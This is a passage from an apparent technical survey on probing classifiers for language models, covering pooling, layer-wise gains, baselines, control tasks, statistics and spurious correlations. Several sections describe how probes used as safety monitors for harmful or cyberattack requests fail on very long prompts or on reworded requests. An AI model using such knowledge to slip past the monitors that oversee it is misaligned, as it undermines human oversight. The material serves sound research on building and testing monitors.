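Across the 16 models, the contribution of the question grew with model size, and this growth came from the later layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the last letter was less readable at the final token of the question than at the word (25.7 points above the floor against 30.7). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was more readable at the final token of the question (43.4 against 34.4).

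The larger models' final tokens therefore can't just contain a copy of what a linear probe reads at the word. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether these models combine information from several of the word's tokens, compute something new, or convert the information into a more linear form. A joint probe over the word's tokens, which they did not run, could help narrow this down. If a linear joint probe matched the score at the answer, combining information from the tokens would be enough to explain that score. If only a joint MLP matched it, the later layers would be doing more than combining that information.

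Word length is a good candidate for information that is split across tokens. Probes at the word's own tokens recovered it no better than the floor, but probes at the end of the question, after three worked examples, scored 38.3 points above the floor. A model could compute a word's length by adding up the lengths of its tokens. The last token's length isn't enough to give the total, and neither is the mean token length, which is three for both a word made of one three-letter token and a word made of two such tokens.

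There is no sign that the models prepare the answer at the word itself, although "The last letter of" comes before the word and could have changed its vectors. In all 16 models, the last letter was more readable at the word's tokens when the prompt included this phrase. But a follow-up experiment found a similar effect, of two to five points, from replacing "The word" with "In the word", which contains no question. The models seem to produce the answer at the end of the prompt, much as decoders in the boxes task gathered a box's contents once the question was clear.

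### Combining tokens in one probe

Many researchers want one answer about a whole text, such as whether it asks for something harmful, and don't know in advance which tokens matter. They have to pool the tokens somehow. The simplest choice is to read only the last token, which in a decoder can draw on the entire text. A probe can also give each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and take the mean or the maximum. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and learns from the vectors $h_j$ which tokens should get more weight:

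$$\text{score} = \sum_j a_j s_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)},$$

where $q$ is a vector of learned weights.

These methods can give very different results on long texts. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens that score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when its overall score is above zero. For the attention probe, let $q \cdot h_j$ be 5 at the harmful tokens and 0 elsewhere, so each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

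| Pooling | 50 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.8 | −0.9 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |

The ten harmful tokens get 97% of the attention in the short text but 1.5% in the long one, because the long text has many more harmless tokens.

The maximum doesn't have this problem, but it is more likely to cause a false alarm on longer texts. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

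Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's vectors for a prompt to predict whether the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested whether those probes also worked on long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code.

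They tried several compromises. One takes a moving average that weights each new token's score and the previous average equally, and uses the highest value. Another, MultiMax, learns several scoring rules, takes each rule's maximum over the tokens and adds the results. They selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. In the table, the mean and moving-average probes are linear, while the others first pass each vector through a small MLP.

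| Pooling | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax in both | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
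| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes missed most attacks in long prompts, although the information was still in the vectors. An attention probe read with maxima at test time missed none of them, but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the ordinary attention probe raised no false alarms on long texts but missed many attacks, although they describe it as prone to false alarms. Training on long prompts fixed the problem, so attention isn't unsuitable in principle, but this took 22 times the resources. The ten-token windows performed nearly as well without training on long prompts.

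The rows differ in alarm threshold as well as pooling, because each probe has its own threshold, chosen on separate data. The ranking also depends on the task. On a set of mostly short texts, with training and test examples of the same kind, the plain attention probe did as well as any of the newer designs.

The last token isn't always a good summary of a sentence either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to the vector of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, averaging the token vectors generally worked better than using the last token's vector. The advantage was clear when the sentences differed in a name and usually small when they differed in an object, an attribute or a relation.

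A good pooled score shows that the information is somewhere in the text's vectors, but not which tokens carry it. The weights of an attention probe show which tokens the probe used. If several tokens hold copies of the information, though, the probe may use only one of them.

### Layers and single units

"Where" can also mean which layer. Researchers usually report the layer where a probe is most accurate, but the model may have added most of the information earlier. If accuracy is 60% on the starting vectors and 75%, 80% and 82% after the first three layers, accuracy is highest at the third layer, but 15 of the 22 points gained came from the first.

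Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured these gains with a form of conditional probing that uses the previous layer as its baseline:

$$\text{gain}_i = \text{Acc}([h_i; h_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(h_{i-1}).$$

Kunz and Kuhlmann used probes on seven BERT models, each for a different language, to predict the position of the word that a given word depends on. On average, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1. The first three layers supplied an average of 67% of the total gain, ranging from 27% in the Hebrew model to 79% in the Czech one. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that such results aren't robust across models.

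Information can also become harder to recover partway through a network and then easier again. In the models that Rizwan and colleagues studied, a linear probe could easily identify a token from its own vector in the early layers. This was hardest around the middle of the network and became somewhat easier in later layers.

At the finest scale, a property may be encoded in a single entry of a vector, called a unit, or spread over many. An ordinary linear probe doesn't distinguish these cases, because it can recover a bit $x$ perfectly whether a model encodes it as $(x, 0)$ or $(0.7x, 0.7x)$.

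Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, reversed the usual direction of probing. They used the grammatical features on which two sentences differ to predict the distance between BERT's vectors for them, first with all 768 units of a layer and then with one unit at a time. The whole layer was more predictable than a typical unit, so at least some of the information is spread out. But from the fourth layer on, a growing number of individual units were about as predictable as the whole layer.

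In layer 5, the units formed groups that each responded mainly to one feature, such as tense or whether the sentence was a question. Predictions were best with between 10 and 100 units. Linear probes decoded the most important features perfectly at every layer, so their scores did not reveal this specialisation.

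## What must a probe's score beat?

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. That depends on what other predictors would score on the same task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, report two similar scores, both from ordinary probes on GPT-2. A linear probe sorted names and similar phrases into types, such as organisations and dates, with 87.8% accuracy. An MLP probe decided whether two expressions in a sentence, such as "Disney" and "it", referred to the same thing, with 87.1% accuracy.

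| Predictor | Type of name | Same referent |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.6% | 50.0% |
| Most common label | 15.9% | 78.3% |
| Same probe on GPT-2 with random weights | 29.8% | 78.3% |
| Probe on trained GPT-2 | 87.8% | 87.1% |

The first score is 58 points above the best of the other predictors, and the second is less than nine points above. The first is therefore much stronger evidence that GPT-2 learned something relevant to the task.

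### Reading only the words

The easiest baselines to beat are random guessing and always predicting the most common class. A harder one is a classifier that receives the text but not the model's vectors. This classifier usually uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives less weight to words that are common in other texts. TF-IDF ignores word order, except within short phrases in some versions.

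*From Encoding to Generation* lets us compare several baselines on one task, in which a probe has to identify which of ten emotions a description conveys. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports these scores:

| Predictor | Accuracy | What a probe rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0% | Luck, if the test set is large enough |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | That the probe would score as well if the training labels had no link to the vectors |
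| Probe on the starting vectors | 54.5% | That the model's lookup table accounts for the whole score |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% | That word counts account for the whole score |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% | |

The probe scores almost 54 points above chance but only nine above TF-IDF. Most of its success could come from words that reveal the emotion.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's score as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a majority-class baseline and a text-only classifier. The study reports the margin over the stronger of the two.

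That margin is sometimes small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes with TF-IDF at detecting responses that tell users what they want to hear. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Gemma 3's responses, TF-IDF scored 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama 3.1's responses, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. The gap was larger for sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, where a probe scored 0.97 and TF-IDF scored 0.83 because word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly.

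A probe can also beat a baseline on average but not in every category. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes probes that identify the kind of step a model is taking in its written reasoning. They beat text-only classifiers overall, but not at recognising steps that break a problem into parts, which tend to use stock phrases.

A powerful enough text classifier could match any probe, so beating TF-IDF shows only that the vectors make available information that word counts miss. TF-IDF also needs enough training data for a fair comparison. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF's AUROC for toxic language was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts but 0.836 with 500.

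### Static vectors and untrained copies

Static word vectors are a stronger baseline than word counts, because they reflect how people use each word across a large collection of text. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from their names. With an MLP, the average error was 2,612 km for word2vec and 3,315 km for BERT-large, the best of the five language models. With a linear probe, BERT-large did better, with an error of 3,077 km against 3,447 km for word2vec. Liétard and colleagues conclude that the language models encode little more geography than word2vec. But their word2vec vectors were trained on 150 billion words of news, and BERT on only 3.3 billion words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of processing words in context.

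A copy of the model with random weights is a better match, since it has the same design and number of layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such copies should be a standard baseline. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

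To check for similar errors in probing, the paper compares a trained model with $B = 100$ randomised copies and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model}}{B + 1}.$$

If three copies did at least as well, $p$ would be $4/101 \approx 0.04$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Linear probes for sentiment on BERT clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. A random copy still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words tend to be positive, or tend to be verbs. The paper cautions that a layer whose probe doesn't beat the random copies may still have the information, since much of it may already be in the starting vectors.

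The baseline score also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In an experiment on place names, copies of a small Pythia model kept their trained starting vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The starting vectors alone gave about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing the trained model with these copies shows what the layers add, but measuring the total effect of training requires fully random copies.

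Comparing results with those from randomised models has also exposed problems in other methods. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tests sparse autoencoders, which split a model's vectors into many candidate features. A language model then describes these features. The descriptions scored about as well for randomised transformers as for trained ones.

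### Labels that a probe can only memorise

A good score on a randomized copy of the model could mean that the probe itself learned the task. Researchers often check for this by shuffling the training labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling lowered accuracy on a three-way task from 69–91%, depending on the model, to chance (about 33%).

Shuffling the labels can show that a probe's score depends on a link between the vectors and the labels, but not how much the probe can memorise. Knowing the random label of one training example doesn't help to predict the label of a new one, so even a probe that memorised the entire training set would score at chance on the test set.

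Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made memorisation measurable by giving each word a fixed random label. For parts of speech, their control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the texts.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word, so that each tag is about as common as in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
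3. Relabel the training and test texts, giving "dog" that tag wherever it occurs.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same vectors with these labels, and test it.

The probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its vector and remembering its tag. For words that weren't in the training texts, it can only guess. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The results for ELMo's first layer were:

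| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points better on the random ones. Its tiny advantage on the real tags could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Reducing it to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, didn't help.

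The errors suggest how a less selective probe uses its extra capacity. The large MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined the final "-s" with the signs of a proper noun, which the linear probe couldn't do.

A probe that predicts which word another word depends on needs a different control task, because its answer is a position in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word a rule that always linked it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The MLP got 92.3% of the real links right and 93.0% of the random ones, for a selectivity of −0.7.

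### Two layers change places

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The table gives the linear probe's results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained recurrent layer that takes ELMo's starting vectors as input.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

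Probes on layer 1 score 0.6 points higher on accuracy than probes on layer 2, but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on layer 1 because words are easier to identify from that layer, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

This is a good reason not to conclude from accuracy alone that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, but it doesn't establish that layer 2 does. A layer that only made words harder to recognise would have a lower control score, and so higher selectivity, without encoding any more about parts of speech. When Hewitt and colleagues later used conditional probing, layer 1 again scored slightly higher.

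### Where selectivity misleads

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to sentences. Control tasks need items that recur, so that a probe can memorise an item's random label in training and use it again in the test. Most sentences occur only once, so giving each one a fixed random label would be the same as shuffling the labels.

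Aduah and Meyer (2025) faced this limit in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. They built a control task for parts of speech in six languages, and selectivity was positive at every layer in all of them except Igbo. They instead compared each model with a randomised copy for names, which can span several words, and with an untrained recurrent network for news topics.

Selectivity also has no natural zero. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probed two Pythia models at 19 points in their training. For a word's depth in the syntax tree and its distance from the word it depends on, selectivity rose steadily but was negative throughout. Both properties depend on the sentence, so they are harder to read from the vectors than the word's identity. On tasks about how often sequences of tokens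 occur, selectivity was higher than the real score. The test sequences hadn't appeared in training, so the control probes did worse than predicting the average and their $R^2$ was negative. For example, a real score of 0.30 and a control score of −0.05 would give a selectivity of 0.35.

*Probing via Prompting* found a more basic problem. Li, Cotterell and Sachan had GPT-2 do the probing itself. They placed the word in question after the sentence, put 200 trainable vectors in front, and read the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. They compared this method with ordinary probes on parts of speech:

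| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the random copy of GPT-2, prompting did barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn very little on its own. Yet it has the lowest selectivity of the three. If accuracy on random tags (last column) depended only on the probe's ability to memorise, it would be about the same on both versions of GPT-2, but for prompting it fell from 74.5% to 7.7% on the random copy. Accuracy on random tags therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the model's vectors, and prompting has lower selectivity because it makes good use of them.

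High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a good score, but doesn't rule out other explanations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property, which is too strong a claim.

Low selectivity can still be a useful warning. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained an MLP probe to predict an object's colour and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses. For one Llama model, the probe scored 82.4% on the real labels and 88.2% on the random ones, and the results were similar for five other models. There were only about eight colours, so the probe could usually get the answer right by listing the common ones. Without the random-label control, the study would have wrongly reported success for all six models.

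### Controls for position

Researchers can assign the random labels by a feature other than word identity when that feature is the likely shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, assigned them by position. They had a model reason in writing, took its vector at one token of the reasoning, and inserted it into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe had to predict this label from the vector.

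Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For one, they gave each position a single random label, shared by every question in the task. For the other, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at the same position, so each position kept its true success rate. The table gives AUROC averaged over 25 tasks.

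| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control measures how well a probe can recognise positions, much as the original control task does for words. The second is more relevant because it measures how much recognising positions would help with the real task. Recognising positions helps only slightly, and the real probe beat this control on every task in both models. But a probe could still beat both controls by detecting easy questions, if the vectors from those questions recover the answer more often at every position.

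### How many examples are enough?

A score of 87.8% on 500 test examples has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points. With 10,000 examples, the margin is about 0.6 points. These margins assume that the examples are independent, and many tokens from one text provide less evidence than the same number from different texts. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the vectors from a question in the same split, so they never tested a probe on reasoning it had partly seen in training.

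When two probes make predictions about the same examples, McNemar's test compares only the examples on which one is right and the other wrong. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of examples that only the first or only the second gets right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose only the first probe is right on 60 of 1,000 examples and only the second is right on 40. The statistic is $20^2/100 = 4$, so the two-point difference in accuracy is just significant. With 250 examples and the same proportions, the counts would be 15 and 10 and the statistic would be 1, which is not significant.

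Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used this test to find how many examples a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For predicting tense, 4,096 test examples were enough to show that BERT's vectors are better than static GloVe vectors, but 1,024 weren't. For detecting swapped words, even 16,384 examples weren't enough to distinguish a linear probe's score from an MLP's.

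They also proposed a formula that uses a small pilot study to estimate how much training data is needed. For BERT and GloVe, its estimates ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot, although about 16,000 were enough in practice. The formula assumes the worst case and is very sensitive to the difference found in the pilot, so repeating the comparison on increasingly large samples seems more reliable.

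The amount of training data affects the probe's score too. Wang and colleagues' part-of-speech probes had a typical accuracy of 82% with about 177,000 training words and 72% with about 2,800. The emotion probe's accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. The last 80 examples per emotion added only 0.4 points, so more data probably wouldn't have helped much.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores makes a result look better than it is. Suppose probes on 24 layers all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 63% on average. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only training data and then scores it on held-out examples.

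### Measuring errors in kilometres

Accuracy doesn't suit numerical properties such as latitude. Liétard and colleagues instead trained a control probe on randomly permuted targets, so that Paris might have the coordinates of Lima, and calculated

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

For the linear probe on BERT-large, this was $1 - 3077/6911 = 0.555$, meaning that the probe's error was 55.5% smaller than the control's. The probe still misplaced cities by more than 3,000 km on average, which is often only accurate enough to get the continent right.

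The ratio can mislead because each probe is compared with its own control. On BERT-large, the MLP's error of 3,315 km was larger than the linear probe's, but its control's error was 7,997 km, so its error reduction was also larger, at 0.585. The problem was more serious when linear probes predicted the populations of countries. GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models but the highest error reduction (0.372), while word2vec had the smallest error and the lowest reduction (−0.242). $R^2$ avoids this problem by comparing every probe with the same rule, which always predicts the average.

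### Rare properties

For a rare property, accuracy can favour a useless predictor over a useful one. On one of Mehrafarin and Konstas's tasks, only 4% of Llama's vectors recovered the answer, so always predicting failure would be right 96% of the time. A probe that correctly classified 90% of the recovering vectors and 90% of the others would be more useful, but its accuracy would be only 90%.

AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. But it can be high even when the probe raises many false alarms. The imagined probe flags 1,320 vectors, of which only 27% are recovering. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) reflects such false alarms, because it averages precision over thresholds. Its chance level is the share of positive examples, so it needs its own baseline. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* weighted seven kinds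 of reasoning step equally, so chance AUPRC was $1/7 \approx 0.143$. The probes had an AUPRC of 0.898 and an AUROC of 0.973 at the start of the reasoning.

### Better than chance, or perfect

Beating a baseline shows only that the vectors contain some information about a property. To claim that a model encodes the property for every input, a researcher also needs to know how close the score is to the best possible score.

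Belinkov lists three common estimates of that upper bound: human performance, the best published system, and a model trained for the task that isn't restricted to the frozen vectors. If people agreed with the labels 90% of the time and the best baseline scored 80%, a probe scoring 87.8% would be 78% of the way from the baseline to human performance. None of these estimates is a strict limit, since a probe could outperform people or the best published system.

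On artificial tasks, the right answers are certain, so the upper bound is 100%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests small models on three tasks: whether a count so far is odd or even, how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested, and the order of three items after a series of rearrangements. Guessing from position in the sequence alone would score 50.0%, 24.2% and 17.7%. The probes scored at least 99.97% on the first task and 100% on the second. On the third, the probe on a transformer scored 93.8%, which is far better than chance, but the score doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from the model or the probe.

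Even a perfect test score leaves some uncertainty. If a probe is right on all 1,000 independent test examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### What a failed probe shows

A low score is only weak evidence that a property is absent, because the probe may be too weak, have too little training data or be applied to the wrong tokens. Linear probes failed to recover disc colours from a model trained on Othello games because the model encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

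A layer may encode a property even if a probe scores no higher on it than on a baseline. An MLP probe for parts of speech scored 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on the untrained layer. But its selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on the untrained one, which suggests that it relied less on recognising words in the second layer.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that none of its decoders could recover an object's colour from a model's activations, even though adding a certain vector to those activations could make most of the models tested name the colour. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar mismatch for Qwen on questions about causation. Their probe's AUROC was 0.52, almost chance, yet directions built from the same vectors raised the model's accuracy from 56% to 86%. The probe could fail where the directions worked because it looked for one pattern shared by all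 the questions, while each direction came from a single question's vectors.

A negative result is more convincing if the same kind of probe, with the same number of examples, can find another property known to be in those vectors. The margin of error also matters, since a score of 52% on a balanced yes-or-no task is good evidence against a large effect if the margin is 3 points, but not if it is 15. Aduah and Meyer found that some layers did worse than the untrained network at identifying news topics in Luganda. They couldn't explain why, but suggest that the models may have had too little Luganda text to learn from.

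## Has the probe found the property or something correlated with it?

A probe for harmful requests can beat random guessing, word counts and an untrained copy of the model without detecting harm. Suppose a researcher takes all the harmful requests from one collection, mostly short "how to" questions about weapons and drugs, and all the harmless ones from another. A trained model's vectors contain a lot of information about topic and phrasing, so a probe can use that to tell the collections apart. It does just as well on the test examples, because they come from the same two collections. It can also beat the baselines, because a trained model may capture topic and phrasing better than word counts or random weights do.

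*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can predict a property from a correlated feature, using vectors that contain the feature but not the property. When the two were uncorrelated, the probe was right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose with the correlation. If two yes-or-no features agree in 90% of examples, a probe that reads only one of them predicts the other with 90% accuracy.

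### Breaking the correlation

The main remedy is to train the probe on data from one source and test it on data from another, preferably one where the suspected correlation is reversed. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did this with statements about cities. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and probable. In "The city of Paris is not in France", "France" is still a likely last word, but the statement is false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama 2 gave it was 0.85 for the plain statements and −0.63 for the negated ones, so a probe that had learned probability would do badly on the negated statements.

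Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect whether text that made no factual claims ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes predicted truth well on some datasets where true statements were probable, but did worse than chance on some where they weren't. Truth probes must therefore detect more than how plausible the text is.

### Harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful requests on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes took the last token's vector at the last layer as input. The harmless training examples came from the Alpaca dataset, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

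| Test data | Correct answer | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | both | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

Within each new dataset, every example has the same correct label, so a probe that always output "harmless" would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench. Each probe's average accuracy across the two datasets is between 45% and 58%, which is at best slightly better than guessing.

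A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data, usually above 95%. High scores on this data therefore don't require detecting harm, though the probes may have reached theirs in a different way. To test what the probes were detecting, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests harmful. They also mislabelled 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

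When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions. The results fit that conclusion, but the improvement after rephrasing is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because similar probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless even when they were harmful. Any rewording that made the text less familiar might have raised the score.

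Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. On new data, a probe might still score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, but with all the scores below the threshold. The problem looks less severe when measured by AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 16 of 17 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on held-out ones. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Training on many datasets probably also made the problem less severe, since Wang and colleagues' probes had seen only two.

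Eleven of Fomin's datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identified the dataset also predicted the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But probes also got worse on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets can't fully explain the drop.

Fomin looked for shortcuts by checking whether a feature's weight $w_j$ survived when one dataset was left out of training:

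$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight without dataset $i$. If a feature for email formatting had a weight of 2 with all the datasets and 0.4 without a collection of emails, $r_j$ would be at most 0.2. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features depended on particular datasets. However, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, point out that the earlier study did not find these shortcuts to be the cause of the drop.

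### Language proficiency

Teachers grade language learners on a European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested whether models represent proficiency the same way across languages. They trained probes on seven models, using 6,049 learner texts from nine collections in seven languages, and merged the top two levels.

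A probe could use many shortcuts to predict the level of texts in these data. In the Italian collection, 96% of the texts are at level A2 or B1, so recognising Italian narrows the level to those two for almost every text. One English collection consists of essays on a single topic, and about three quarters of them are at B2 or above, so recognising the topic also helps predict the level.

The study scores probes by quadratic weighted kappa:

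$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error in levels}}{\text{mean squared error expected by chance}}.$$

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The baseline used only text length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Test texts | Probes, mean $\kappa$ | Text lengths only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From collections used in training | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
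| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

Part of the drop may come from how $\kappa$ is calculated. Suppose a probe is one level off for 20% of texts and right about the rest. If the texts are spread evenly over five levels, the squared error expected by chance is 4 and $\kappa$ is $1 - 0.2/4 = 0.95$. If they are split evenly between two neighbouring levels, the expected error is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is only 0.6. Single collections often cover a narrow range of levels, so $\kappa$ can be lower on them even if the predictions are just as good. This affects the baseline too, so the shrinking difference between the probes and the baseline is better evidence than the drop in the probes' scores. On new collections, the probes add little to what can be predicted from the text's length.

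### Mass-mean probes

A language model learns to predict likely text, and ungrammatical sentences tend to be unlikely, so a probe for grammaticality might only be detecting how probable a sentence is. But an ungrammatical sentence can be fairly probable if its error is common, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and a grammatical sentence can be improbable if it describes something bizarre.

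Two studies from 2026 tested whether models represent the difference. One of them, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used mass-mean probes, which Marks and Tegmark had proposed for studying truth. A mass-mean probe averages the vectors in each class and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x).$$

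Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average vectors for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The researcher first centres the vectors around zero, so that a positive score means "grammatical", and then computes the probe directly from the averages, without optimisation.

Ordinary training can give a different direction. Suppose a grammatical sentence adds $(1, 0)$ to the vector and an ungrammatical one adds $(-1, 0)$, while a long sentence adds $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a short one adds $(-0.5, -0.5)$.

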